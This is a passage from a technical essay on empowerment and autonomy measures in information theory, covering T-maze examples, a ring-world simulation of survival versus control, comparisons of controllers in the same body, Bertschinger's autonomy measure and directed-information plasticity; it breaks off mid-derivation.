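Applying the repair to information gain causes a more serious problem in this maze. The arrow is valuable only because it helps the agent find the cheese, and the reward observation at the cue is "none" wherever the arrow points. A one-step agent that counted only information from reward observations would therefore expect to learn nothing at the cue and lose its reason to go there. It would need to plan at least two steps ahead to recognize the arrow's value.

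### Two steps instead of one

With a horizon of two steps, the result depends on whether the agent can react to the arrow. Three actions give nine fixed sequences. In eight of them the agent enters an arm, stays there, and observes cheese or a shock with equal probability. Visiting the cue first doesn't change these probabilities, because the arm is chosen in advance. The ninth sequence, Cue followed by Cue, ends with an arrow. If only the final observation counts, as it did for Klyubin and colleagues in 2008, the nine sequences amount to two options, and open-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

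Closed-loop empowerment is still log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, because the agent can go to the cue and then follow the arrow, go against it or stay. More complicated plans, such as following a left arrow but staying after a right arrow, mix the results of these three and don't raise the maximum.

The difference of 0.585 bits equals the gain from visiting the cue in the one-step calculation. Capdepuy distinguishes context, which the agent has before it starts to act, from feedback, which arrives while it is acting. The arrow is feedback when empowerment is calculated from the start of the maze, and context when it is calculated from the cue. A calculation that allows for feedback already includes, at the start, everything the arrow will let the agent do, so the agent gains no further empowerment by reaching the cue.

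This comparison comes closer than the others to detecting something about how an agent acts, because only an agent that responds to what it sees can use the additional 0.585 bits. But closed-loop empowerment still describes the best available plan, so an agent whose sensors let it see the arrow has the same value in the same maze even if it never looks.

The advantage of reacting to the arrow disappears if we count both observations instead of only the last. Entering an arm first gives cheese twice or a shock twice. Cue then Left gives a left arrow and cheese, or a right arrow and a shock. Cue then Right gives the opposite pairings, and staying at the cue gives the same arrow twice. These four sets of results don't overlap, so fixed sequences now provide log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Letting the agent react to the arrow doesn't increase this, because its three choices at the cue and the single option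 of entering an arm first still make four.

So an agent that must choose blindly, and gets the cheese only half the time, can have 2 bits, while one that can get it every time has 1.585 bits on the usual count. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The larger one measures how well the agent's actions can be inferred from the full record.

### Why free information cannot lower the average

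The hypothesis that exploration increases empowerment is based on a rule, which Salge and colleagues take from Capdepuy, that free information about the state never lowers empowerment on average. Capdepuy derives the rule from the fact that capacity is a convex function of the channel, so the capacity of an average of channels never exceeds the average of their capacities.

Let K be some news that the agent might receive before acting, such as the direction of an arrow. Before it arrives, the agent's beliefs about its actions are an average over the possible messages:

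p(o | a) = Σ p(k) p(o | a, k)

Suppose the agent chooses its actions with whatever probabilities are best without the news, and keeps them after the news arrives. Since its choice doesn't depend on K, the mutual information between its action and the result together with the news is I(A; O | K). This can't be less than I(A; O), because adding K to what the agent knows can't make its action harder to infer. The agent can then choose new probabilities for each message, which can only raise the value further. Averaging over the messages gives

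Σ p(k) E(k) ≥ E

where E is empowerment before the news and E(k) is empowerment after message k. The T-maze passes through each stage: 1 bit without the arrow, 1.5 bits with the arrow and the old probabilities, and 1.585 bits with the new ones.

The guarantee holds only on average, so a single observation can lower empowerment. Suppose a person is in a room with one door, which is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Trying the door gets them out half the time, so they have 0.322 bits of empowerment. If they learn that the door is unlocked, their empowerment rises to 1 bit, and if they learn that it is locked, it falls to 0. The average after learning is 0.5 bits, which is higher than before.

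A weather report doesn't change an agent's empowerment in the maze, because it is irrelevant to what any action there will do. Information about an action's effect may not change empowerment either. Capdepuy describes a corridor of two cells in which an agent can move left, move right or stay, and then perceives its position. The effect of staying depends on where the agent starts, but it can always reach the left cell by moving left and the right cell by moving right, so it has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not it knows where it is. But in a corridor of three cells, an agent that knows only that it is at one of the two ends has 0.58 bits, and learning which end raises this to 1 bit.

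The average in the theorem also uses the agent's own probabilities for what it will observe. Suppose the agent that is 90 per cent sure the cheese is on the left consults an arrow that is correct nine times in ten. If the arrow points left, the agent's confidence rises to 98.8 per cent and its empowerment from 1.29 to 1.52 bits. If the arrow points right, it cancels the agent's earlier belief, leaving even odds and 1 bit of empowerment. The agent gives a left-pointing arrow a probability of 0.82, so it expects to have 1.43 bits on average.

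But if the cheese is on the right, the arrow points right nine times in ten, and the agent's average subjective empowerment after the visit is only 1.05 bits. The evidence has improved the agent's beliefs but lowered its subjective empowerment on average. When an agent starts with false confidence, a fall in the measure may mean it is learning, which is a problem for using rising empowerment to detect successful exploration.

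The theorem also applies to what an agent remembers. Capdepuy simulated an agent on an eight-by-eight grid that could sense only whether there was a wall on each side of it. Without memory, its one-step empowerment was 0.25 bits. He then searched for a six-state memory, updated from the agent's past actions and sensor readings, that would give the agent more information about its surroundings. The best memories found by two search methods raised empowerment to 0.42 and 0.53 bits, because their states came to indicate roughly where the agent was on the grid.

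Here two agents with the same body in the same world have different empowerment because they differ in memory. Memory is part of the controller, so empowerment can reflect one part of the controller, as long as the analyst includes it in the context. Empowerment reflects how much the agent knows about its position, so a map would have the same effect as a memory.

The same applies to the cue. An agent ends up with 1.585 bits whether it walks to the arrow, is carried there, or stays at the start and hears from a bystander where the cheese is. The inequality treats all three cases the same way because K stands for the information, and the formula has no term for how the agent got it.

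## A ring world whose parts can be switched off

The agent in the T-maze never wears out. It prefers cheese but would keep working without any, so its empowerment doesn't depend on maintaining itself. Ioannis Tsiokos adds upkeep to the calculation in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a 2026 preprint. He thinks people confuse two properties when they call something an agent. He calls the first agenthood, meaning that the system keeps itself going, and the second agency, meaning that it makes a difference to what happens outside it.

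A candle flame does something like maintaining itself, by melting and drawing up wax, but it has no alternatives to choose between. A crane does have alternatives, since it can move loads, but it can't refuel or mend itself.

To study the two properties separately, Tsiokos simulated a small system on a ring of positions. He could switch features of this world on or off and recalculate after each change.

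### A budget, a damage bit and three measures

The system can move left, move right or repair itself. It has a budget, and an action that needs more than the budget holds has no effect. It also has a damage bit, which is 0 when the system is intact and 1 when damaged. Noise can flip this bit to 1, and a repair sets it back to 0. A clock alternates between two phases, and some versions add a skill level.

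Tsiokos measures three things. The first is the set of survivable states, which mathematicians call the viability kernel. The computation starts with every state that counts as safe, for example every state with at least one unit of budget. It then removes each state from which no action within budget is certain to lead to another state in the set. Removing a state can leave others without such an action, so the step repeats until nothing changes. If every action uses one unit and the budget never refills, a system with one unit will have none after its next action, so the first round removes that state. The second round removes the two-unit state, because it leads to the one-unit state, and eventually no states remain.

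The requirement is strict, because a state drops out if every affordable action has even a tiny chance of leading outside the set.

The second measure is empowerment restricted to action sequences whose actions together use no more than the system's starting budget. The outcome is the system's position on the ring after the last step. Two systems at the same position can have different empowerment if one has a larger starting budget. Tsiokos reports the median over the survivable states.

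The third measure asks whether a coarse description of the system settles down. Each coarse label gives the position, budget and clock phase but leaves out the damage bit. For each label, Tsiokos starts the system with equal probability in every full state that fits the label, runs a fixed policy for two steps, and notes the most likely label at the end. If another two steps from that label lead back to the same label, the description has settled. The score is the share of labels that fail, so 0 is the best result and 1 the worst. (Two steps are one full cycle of the clock. After an odd number of steps the phase would differ, and every label would fail.)

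Tsiokos defines an agent as something with at least one survivable state, mostly stable labels, and empowerment above zero in its survivable states.

### When the order of moves matters

In one version of the ring, the distance of a move depends on the clock phase. Suppose, for illustration, that a move covers one cell in the first phase and two in the second, and that moves never fail. A system that starts in the first phase and goes left then right ends one cell to the right of its start. If it goes right then left, it ends one cell to the left. Two moves in the same direction take it three cells that way. On a large enough ring, these four sequences have four distinct results, which gives 2 bits.

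If every move covers one cell, left-right and right-left both return the system to its starting point. That leaves only three distinct results, which give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. With a single step, timing makes no difference, because the system can end up on the left or right in either version.

Tsiokos found this pattern in his noisy ring, where the values are lower:

| Horizon | Distance depends on timing | Distance doesn't depend on timing |
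|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.0493 bits | 1.0493 bits |
| 2 steps | 1.6613 bits | 1.1218 bits |
| 3 steps | 1.6328 bits | 1.1034 bits |
| 4 steps | 1.6894 bits | 1.0856 bits |
| 5 steps | 1.6627 bits | 1.0719 bits |

At two steps, timing raises empowerment from the equivalent of about 2.2 distinguishable options to about 3.2. Looking more than two steps ahead adds little, and without the timing effect the value slowly falls, probably because noise builds up at each step while only the final position counts.

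He also compared moving left then right with moving right then left from one starting state. He used total variation distance, which is 0 when two sequences give every final position the same probability and 1 when they have no final position in common. The distance was 0.672 with the timing effect and 0.096 without it, so the order of moves seems to matter at least slightly in both versions. Tsiokos treats the second value as zero up to numerical tolerance, but it is too large for a rounding error.

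An analyst who looked only one step ahead would conclude that the two systems have the same control. Their empowerment differs at two steps because of a rule about how far moves carry. The system with more empowerment doesn't plan better or choose differently.

### Skill as a less slippery floor

Skill has three levels, and moves go wrong less often at each higher level. Tsiokos set all costs to zero so that the budget would have no effect, then calculated two-step empowerment for undamaged states at each level. The medians were 0.73, 1.00 and 1.34 bits.

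More reliable moves raise empowerment because the result then gives more information about the action. If the only moves are left and right and each goes the wrong way one time in ten, one-step empowerment is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits. If each goes wrong one time in a hundred, it is 0.92 bits.

Tsiokos interprets the increase as the effect of learning, and describes a more skilled system as one with a better internal model or controller. The T-maze experiment lacked this kind of difference between agents. But in the ring world, skill is a number that changes the probability of slipping. Grit on an icy floor would have the same effect, and the calculation would give the same result in both cases. The three medians also compare states that differ in skill, rather than one system before and after it learns.

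A stronger experiment would train the controller and keep the floor unchanged. Ordinary empowerment would then stay the same, because its calculation doesn't include the controller. Whether skill raises empowerment depends on where the analyst draws the line between controller and body. Better reflexes for keeping a walker upright raise empowerment if they count as part of the body that carries out the command "step left", but not if they count as part of the controller.

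### Switching off one part at a time

Salge and colleagues count it among empowerment's advantages that one can still calculate a comparable value after an agent's body has changed completely. Tsiokos relies on this in his main comparison, where he changes one setting at a time and recalculates all three measures. Empowerment is at a horizon of two steps:

| Setting | Survivable states | Median empowerment | Share of labels that fail |
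|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 64 | 1.661 bits | 0.333 |
| No timing effect | 64 | 1.122 bits | 0.333 |
| More noise | 64 | 1.153 bits | 0.333 |
| Imperfect repair | 64 | 1.557 bits | 0 |
| Learning on | 128 | 1.831 bits | 0.333 |
| No costs | 64 | 0.794 bits | 1 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 bits, by convention | 0 |

The rows for timing and noise are the best evidence that empowerment and the ability to survive are separate properties. In both, the system has as many survivable states as before, but its empowerment is about half a bit lower. A system can therefore lose some control over its surroundings without becoming less able to survive.

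When learning is switched on, the number of survivable states doubles, but this may not mean that survival is easier. Skill is part of the state, so the calculation may count the same situation once for each level of skill.

The row without costs is harder to explain, because median empowerment fell to less than half. Tsiokos attributes the change to which sequences of moves the system can carry out. But removing costs can only add sequences, and empowerment is a maximum over them, so if the moves had the same effects as before, each state's empowerment would stay the same or rise. The setting must therefore also have changed the effects of the moves or the states included in the median.

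### What the zero without repair means

When Tsiokos removes the repair action, no survivable states remain. In this comparison, a state is safe if the budget is at least one unit, whether or not the system is damaged. So no combination of the remaining actions can guarantee that the budget never runs out.

Tsiokos sets empowerment in that row to 0 bits by convention, not by calculating a capacity, because there are no survivable states over which to take a median. He argues that actions have meaning only for a system that can last. That may be reasonable for some purposes, but a man with a fatal illness can still change a great deal before he dies. The ring system without repair may likewise be able to move left and right for some time before it fails.

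The convention also prevents the most useful comparison. In the timing row, empowerment falls while survival stays the same. The row without repair could have shown the opposite, a system that can't last but still has control. Calculating ordinary empowerment for the doomed states would show whether they have any control, and the value might well be above zero.

The evidence on labels is mixed too. In a separate experiment, a system that couldn't repair itself and always moved right had the worst possible score, 1. A system that repaired itself whenever it was damaged, and otherwise moved right, had a perfect score of 0. Tsiokos concludes that a system needs maintenance to count as a stable object. But position is part of the label, so one would expect a system that always moves right to fail however well it is maintained. In the table above, the result is reversed, with the system without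 repair scoring 0 and the complete system 0.333, so the score seems to measure both falling apart and moving.

### Survival and control with incompatible actions

Tsiokos also varied the probability of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the budget each repair used from 0 to 7 units. This time a state counted as safe only if the system was undamaged and had budget left. Across the 64 combinations, the number of survivable states ranged from 0 to 56 and median empowerment from 0 to 2.32 bits (about log₂ 5). Tsiokos describes a boundary beyond which noise makes repairs necessary faster than the system's budget allows.

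Under his definition of survival, the cost of a repair can produce such a boundary, but the amount of noise can't. A state is survivable only if survival is guaranteed, and any chance of damage removes that guarantee. A 10 per cent chance of damage therefore has the same effect on the set of survivable states as a 70 per cent chance. To find out how much noise a system can withstand, one would have to calculate its probability of surviving for some length of time.

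The strict definition also causes a conflict between survival and empowerment. If damage can follow any move, the system can guarantee that it stays undamaged only by repairing itself at every step. But the empowerment calculation includes any sequence of actions the system has the resources to carry out, even if it's unsafe. The system may therefore be counted as surviving because it could always repair itself, and as having control because it could move instead, although it can't do both.

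One could fix this by counting only sequences that keep the system within its survivable states. A system that must repair at every step would then have a single permitted sequence and 0 bits of empowerment. Sustainable empowerment, from the work on block-building agents, similarly ignores places from which an agent couldn't return. With this change, the calculation would match Tsiokos's description of an agent, which says the agent must steer what happens outside it while remaining viable.

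### One action, and someone else's action

Two control tests guard against finding agency where there is none. The first uses the system from the first section that keeps changing state but has only one action, so its empowerment is 0 bits. An analyst who instead measured how much its state changed might have called it active.

In the second test, an outside schedule determines what happens next, and the system's actions have no effect. If the analyst correctly treats the schedule as part of the surroundings, empowerment is 0. If the analyst mistakes the schedule for the system's action, the calculation gives 1 bit, because each of the two schedule settings reliably leads to a different result.

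A passenger waiting for a bus is in a similar position. The timetable determines when the bus comes, so an analyst who counted the timetable among the passenger's actions would wrongly conclude that the passenger had a great deal of control over the buses.

Testing by intervention rules out correlations such as the one between umbrellas and wet pavements, but it wouldn't catch this error, because changing the timetable would change when the buses came. The channel from timetable to buses is real and the calculation of its capacity is correct, but the channel doesn't belong to the passenger.

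An agent can make the same mistake about itself. A passenger who believed he controlled the timetable would have a subjective empowerment of 1 bit and an objective empowerment of 0 bits. When the analyst makes the mistake, the supposedly objective value is also wrong, and there is no second value to check it against.

Tsiokos knew which variable was the schedule because he had built the system. He says he assumes the boundary between a system and its surroundings and the list of actions, rather than deriving them from the system's behaviour. Outside a simulation, someone has to choose both before calculating empowerment, and that choice can account for the entire value. Even a correct list of possible actions doesn't show who selects among them.

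### Whether empowerment already includes survival

One might object that empowerment needs no separate measure of survival. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that nothing an agent does in a terminal state, such as death, makes any difference, so its empowerment there is zero. An agent with more empowerment should have a better chance of staying intact, because it has more ways to avoid harm. The paper adds that seeking empowerment over a short horizon will generally lead to different actions from seeking it over a long one.

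This works best when the horizon is longer than the agent's remaining life and the outcome is what the agent itself perceives. An agent that will be dead by the end of the horizon, whatever it does, will then perceive nothing, so its empowerment is 0 bits. With a shorter horizon, approaching death doesn't affect its empowerment.

In the ring world, however, the outcome is the system's position as an outside observer would record it. A system that moves left before breaking down ends up in a different place from one that moves right first. Because the move affects the final position, a system's empowerment can be above zero even if it is certain to break down before the horizon ends.

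Empowerment can also count the ability to destroy oneself. A system that can either continue in its only working state or shut down for good has 1 bit of empowerment, if the observer can tell the two outcomes apart. A system that continues in the same state whatever it does has 0 bits, although it is certain to survive. Empowerment and survival may often go together in worlds where death closes off many options, but the link depends on the world, the horizon and the choice of outcome.

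### Choices behind the numbers

All of these results come from one small artificial world, and Tsiokos doesn't claim that real organisms work the same way. He says the empowerment values depend on what one counts as the outcome. He chose position on the ring, so repairing damage counts as control only through its effect on position. Imperfect repair lowered median empowerment from 1.661 to 1.557 bits, which suggests that damage interferes with movement. If the outcome also included the damage bit, repair would count directly as control.

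The calculation is also open-loop, which is a particular drawback when one studies repair, since the sensible time to repair is after noticing damage.

Tsiokos also does not treat empowerment as a measure of goals. He writes that a system can be aimless despite having high empowerment, or can pursue a goal single-mindedly with little empowerment.

Of his three measures, only the stability of labels depends on the policy the system actually follows. A state is survivable if some policy would keep the system going from there, even if the system follows a different one. Two controllers in identical bodies might start in the same survivable state, but one repairs damage at once while the other uses its whole budget on moves until it can no longer make a repair.

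## One body, different controllers: thermostats, remote control and self-direction

The most direct way to test whether empowerment measures autonomy is to compare different controllers in the same body. If the body, sensors and surroundings are identical, any difference in autonomy must come from the controller, and a measure of autonomy should reflect it.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a plant in the left half and another in the right half. At each step it can go to the left half or the right half, and it stays where it is if it is already there. Its sensor reports which half it is in, and its actions never fail. Four controllers take turns running the robot:

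- A person in the next room steers it with a joystick. To anyone watching the robot, the person's choices are as unpredictable as coin tosses.
- A fixed rule makes it change halves at every step.
- A random number generator chooses each half equally often.
- A planner wants to keep both plants alive. Each plant needs water every second step, so the planner works out that it must visit them alternately.

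Most people would say that the planner directs itself more than the joystick robot does.

### The same bit for all four

The formula takes a maximum over p(a), so the result does not depend on the controller's own action probabilities. It depends only on p(o | a, s), which is the same for all four controllers because they share a body and a room. The robot has two actions with two distinct results, so its objective potential empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit under every controller.

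Capdepuy writes in his thesis, "The actual controller of the agent is not considered." Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* when they distinguish what an agent could do from what it does. Capdepuy explains that the capacity is the information an agent could send if "some kind of 'free will'" freed its actions from its past. The formula assumes this freedom whether the agent follows a fixed rule or plans. Capdepuy also identifies a channel from an agent's sensors to its actions, but leaves it out of his analysis because it depends on how the agent makes decisions.

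The four values are equal only if the controllers have the same information, as the example of the two rooms with levers showed. If a fault swapped the robot's two commands on half of all days and only the planner had a record of which days, the planner would still have 1 bit of empowerment and the others would have 0. The fixed-rule robot would have 1 bit again if the record were copied into its memory, even if its rule never used the record and the robot kept switching halves as before.

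### A thermostat and a person at the same switch

Philosophers often use the thermostat as an example of something that regulates its surroundings without being an agent. Suppose a heater has one switch, and an hour later a display reads "warm" if the heater was on and "cool" if it was off. A person who uses the switch and reads the display has 1 bit of empowerment over the temperature. A thermostat connected to the same switch and display also has 1 bit. The person may be thinking about guests or the gas bill, while the thermostat only compares a reading with a setting, but this difference doesn't affect their empowerment.

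A better sensor raises both values, as with the box in the grid world. If each hour of heating adds one degree, the room loses no heat and the horizon is three hours, there are four possible final temperatures. A person or device that can read degrees has 2 bits of empowerment, and one that can detect only whether the temperature has passed a threshold has 1 bit.

People usually have far more empowerment than thermostats because they can also open a window, telephone the landlord or leave. Empowerment therefore ranks a person above a thermostat, as most people would, but it does so because of the person's body. A paralysed person who could operate only the heater switch and perceive only the display would have the same empowerment as the thermostat. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*,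 argue that a brain's capacity for agency doesn't shrink just because the body can't carry out its intentions.

High empowerment doesn't require a sophisticated controller either. Capdepuy describes an agent that can jump to any of N positions on a line and perceives where it lands. Its empowerment is log₂ N, the maximum for that world, and it can reach any target in one action with hardly any processing. If it could move only to neighbouring positions, its empowerment would fall, but it would need a better controller, because reaching a target would take several steps and it might have to keep track of its position.

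Capdepuy does see a connection between empowerment and intelligence when empowerment is zero. If nothing an agent does affects what it perceives, all controllers perform equally well on any given task. Information processing uses energy, so he expects evolution to remove such a creature's cognitive machinery. Some empowerment may therefore be necessary before a brain is worth the energy it uses, but we can't infer from this what kind of brain a creature with more empowerment has.

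### Can another version of empowerment include the controller?

One reply is that empowerment was meant to describe how a body connects to its world, so leaving out the controller is not a flaw. This is a good defence of empowerment as a measure of control, but it concedes that autonomy needs a separate measure. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* does this for learning, measuring it separately from empowerment as the number of bits about its surroundings that an agent newly stores in its internal state. That could distinguish a robot that maps the room from one that doesn't. But the joystick robot could make a map while somebody else drove it, so the measure still wouldn't show who was in charge.

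Another reply is to use subjective empowerment, which depends on the controller's beliefs about what its actions do. Capdepuy notes that an agent calculating its own empowerment has to estimate the effects of its actions from experience. In the room with the plants, this can rank the random robot above the planner. The random robot soon tries both actions in both halves, so it estimates their effects well and gets a value near 1 bit. The fixed-rule robot and the planner only ever go right from the left half and left from the right half. If each counts only the actions it has tried from its current half, it gets 0 bits. A programmer could raise both values to 1 bit by giving the robots a complete table of effects, but this would not make the fixed-rule robot any more self-directed.

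The most promising reply is to use actual empowerment, which depends on the agent's policy. Abel and colleagues obtain a version of it by restricting the maximum in their general definition to a single agent, which gives the directed information from that agent's actions to its observations. At each step, this measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the next observation, given the earlier observations.

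If a controller responds to its observations without using randomness, anyone who knows its program and what it has observed can work out its next action. The action therefore provides no further information, and the controller has 0 bits of actual empowerment. This applies to the thermostat, the fixed rule and the planner, however skilful the planner is.

The random robot and the joystick robot, by contrast, each have 1 bit per step. Abel and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions for every possible history of actions and observations. Under that definition, a robot that obeys an unpredictable person and one that obeys a random number generator are the same agent. If the analyst counts the joystick's signals among the robot's observations, its actions become predictable and its value falls to 0, the same as the planner's. The planner therefore doesn't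 score higher than the joystick robot whether or not the signals are counted.

A planner whose goals changed in ways its observations didn't reveal would score above 0. Its choices would be unpredictable for the same formal reason as the joystick robot's, but the cause would be inside the planner. Telling the two apart requires a measure that includes the system's internal state as well as its actions and observations.

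### How far a system determines its own next state

In *Autonomy* (2008), Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost tentatively propose such a measure. They divide the world into a system and its environment, and ask how much the system's present state tells us about its next state once we know the history of the environment. With X for the state of the system and W for the state of the environment, the measure is

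I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Wₜ, Wₜ₋₁, …) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, Wₜ₋₁, …) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Wₜ, Wₜ₋₁, …)

The first entropy on the right is the uncertainty about the system's next state for an observer who has watched only the environment. It is high when the environment doesn't determine what the system does. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's present state, and it is low when the system determines itself. A high score requires the first entropy to be high and the second to be low.

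In the example of the four robots, the system is the robot, including its memory, and the environment is the joystick. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in either half.

- Someone who watches the joystick knows where the joystick robot will go next, so both entropies are 0 and the score is 0 bits.
- The random robot's next half has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not one knows where it is now, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.
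- The fixed-rule robot ignores the joystick, so watching the joystick leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing which half it is in removes all of this, so its score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
- The planner also alternates, so it also scores 1 bit.

Effective empowerment, calculated for each half from the robot's own action probabilities, gives the opposite ranking:

| Controller | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment | Autonomy measure |
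|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a joystick | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Fixed rule | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Random choice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Planner | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Unlike potential empowerment, the autonomy measure separates the robots that run themselves from the one that somebody steers and from the one that acts at random. It does not separate the planner from the fixed-rule robot, because the two behave identically as long as both plants are there. Their difference would show only if the room changed. If someone removed a plant, for example, the planner would stay with the other one, while the fixed-rule robot would keep changing halves.

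### Where the autonomy measure fails

A system can also score well just by staying the same. If a memory chip stores a million random bits that nobody reads or changes, its present state completely determines its next state, and its environment provides no information about it. The chip scores a million bits, compared with 1 for the planner. The chip has plenty of memory, and *Autonomy* (Bertschinger 2009), a later summary of the work, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

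Having only one goal can have the reverse effect. If the room contained only the left plant and the planner always stayed beside it, the planner's next state would be certain. The score would be 0 bits, although the planner would be pursuing its goal as steadily as before.

Under this measure, responding to the environment also counts as being controlled by it. Suppose the planner runs on solar power and goes to whichever half the sun is shining on. If the sunlight moves unpredictably, someone who watches it can tell where the robot will go next, and the robot scores 0 bits. The joystick robot scores 0 for the same reason. But the solar robot follows the light because it needs energy, while the joystick robot obeys whatever signal arrives.

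The measure has a similar problem with learning. A robot that starts in a known state, uses no randomness and learns everything it knows from its environment scores 0 bits however much it has learned, because the complete history of the environment determines its state at every later moment. The score also depends on how much of that history the analyst includes. Including only the last few steps could raise it, because older memories would then count as the robot's own.

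Further difficulties arise when a system affects its environment. If the analyst counts the plants as part of the environment, the fixed-rule robot's score drops from 1 bit to 0, because the freshly watered plant shows where the robot is and someone who watches only the plants can predict its next move. For a system with full control over its environment, *Autonomy* recommends leaving the environment out and using I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ) instead, which restores the 1 bit.

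When a system and its environment influence each other, neither formula is enough to determine how autonomous the system is. A robot that always goes to the drier plant would produce the same record as one that alternates without looking, because the plant just watered is always the wetter one. Bertschinger and his co-authors define a "causal" version of the measure for such cases, but the analyst has to know which parts affect which. Watering a plant by hand would distinguish the two robots, because only the one that looks would change its route.

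The causal version still can't handle synergy, where the system and its environment determine the outcome only in combination. Suppose the joystick has a single button, and the robot stays in its half unless someone presses the button, which makes it cross to the other half. Someone presses it at half of the steps, at random. Knowing only the robot's present half, or only whether the button is pressed, doesn't help us predict the robot's next half, but the two together determine it.

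The original measure gives the robot 1 bit here. If we instead measure how much the button determines once we know where the robot is, we also get 1 bit. There is only 1 bit of uncertainty to explain, so the same bit has been credited twice. A person who could see the robot could use this button to send it wherever he liked, so the robot's full score wouldn't mean that it was free from outside control.

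The researchers also applied their measure to simple automata, an agent moving in space, and gliders in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. The glider leaves its old cells behind as it moves, so the analyst has to decide at each step which cells belong to the system. The researchers also used a 1974 simulation of a structure like a living cell that maintains its own boundary. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues say in an earlier version of the paper that such cases cast doubt on their initial division between system and environment, and raise the question of which side is responsible for an observed effect.

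Researchers have since proposed other measures. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint, applies measures of self-determination to the Game of Life. But Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, reviewed a range of candidate measures and found no consensus on a rigorous, measurable definition of autonomy. One unsettled question, in her view, is whether a system's internal structure should matter at all.

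### Reacting, remembering and adapting

Kagan and colleagues think internal structure does matter. They argue that behaviour can mislead, since the best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, and a system may imitate an agent by quite different means. They instead divide systems into three classes according to how they turn their input x into their output r.

A Class I system only reacts:

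r(t) = g(t) x(t) + noise

The factor g may drift over time but doesn't depend on the input. An ordinary resistor belongs in this category, and Kagan and colleagues also include simple reflexes.

A Class II system can reshape its input and remember earlier inputs, but it always follows the same rule T:

r(t) = T[x(t)] + noise

Their possible medical example is a form of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain respond to things they are not aware of seeing. These people report no sense of agency over their responses.

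In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

rₜ = Tₜ[xₜ] + noise, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, rₜ)

Here G is the rule for changing the rule. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can have agency, but a Class III system may still not be an agent.

They simulated one device from each class. The first was a "thermostatic switch" that alternated between two fixed values of g. The second was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The third was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity and baseline to keep its internal activity near set targets.

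When Kagan and colleagues fed in a regular wave and plotted output against input, the switch's plot stayed on two fixed lines. The ideal memristor traced the same loop in every cycle, because the same voltage produced different currents depending on what had come before. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted. They then raised the wave's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated each device's sensitivity over successive four-second windows. The switch's sensitivity stayed constant and the ideal memristor's settled to a constant, while the adaptive memristor's rose as the wave got faster. With a square wave, the adaptive device's output also fell increasingly out of step with the input. Kagan and colleagues treat these changes as signs of adaptation but don't try to quantify it precisely.

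This classification also separates some of the four robots. The joystick robot passes its input straight to its wheels, so it belongs in Class I. The random robot's output is all noise, so it also fits Class I, with g equal to 0. The fixed-rule robot must track which half it is in, so it belongs in Class II. The planner is in Class II if its method of planning never changes, and in Class III if it revises the method based on what it has done. All four still have 1 bit of potential empowerment. The condition is demanding in that no planner with a fixed method counts as an agent, however elaborate its plans.

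The thermostat is hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also switches fully on or off. The device they simulated doesn't settle the question, because a clock operates its switch regardless of the input. A common household thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees, its output depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling, so it has a memory and seems to belong in Class II.

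The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on how one describes a system. Kagan and colleagues put the ideal memristor in Class II because the equations for its changing resistance stay the same. But the equations for the adaptive memristor's changing sensitivity and baseline also stay the same. If one counted sensitivity and baseline as part of its internal state, a single fixed rule would describe the whole device, and it would belong in Class II. The main difference between the two devices is that the adaptive memristor has additional variables that change slowly, which the analyst can treat as part of either the state or the rule.

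Even with a clear boundary, the classes don't account for where a system's goals come from. The adaptive memristor adjusts itself towards targets that its designers chose. If an engineer installed it between the joystick and the robot's wheels, the whole robot would be in Class III, even though the person in the next room would still be steering it.

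## Plasticity: measuring how far an agent responds to what it observes

Abel and colleagues measure how much an agent's observations influence its later actions, in bits, and call this plasticity. Capdepuy left this path from sensors to actions out of his analysis. Unlike potential empowerment, plasticity depends on the controller, so it can differ between two agents with the same body in the same place.

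The word "plasticity" predates the measure. Abel and colleagues recount that William James used it in 1890 for a structure's capacity to yield to an influence, though not all at once, and that a 1910 book on ants used it for an organism's power to adapt its actions. Neuroscientists mostly use it for changes in the connections between nerve cells, whereas the new definition concerns only behaviour.

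### Counting influence in one direction

Ordinary mutual information can't measure plasticity because it is symmetric. Suppose the wire between a switch and a lamp has come loose, so the lamp goes on and off at random. An agent always sets the switch to "up" first, looks at the lamp, sets the switch to match what it saw (up for lit, down for dark), and looks again. The two settings and the two readings share 1 bit of mutual information. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that the agent controlled the lamp, even though the agent was only copying it.

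Directed information separates the two cases. James Massey defined it in 1990 for conversations in which both sides send messages. It adds up, step by step, how much the X's so far reduce the uncertainty about the current Y, once one knows the earlier Y's:

I(X₁…Xₙ → Y₁…Yₙ) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

For two steps in which the agent acts first, the two directions are

- actions to observations: I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₁, A₂; O₂ | O₁)
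- observations to actions: I(O₁; A₂ | A₁)

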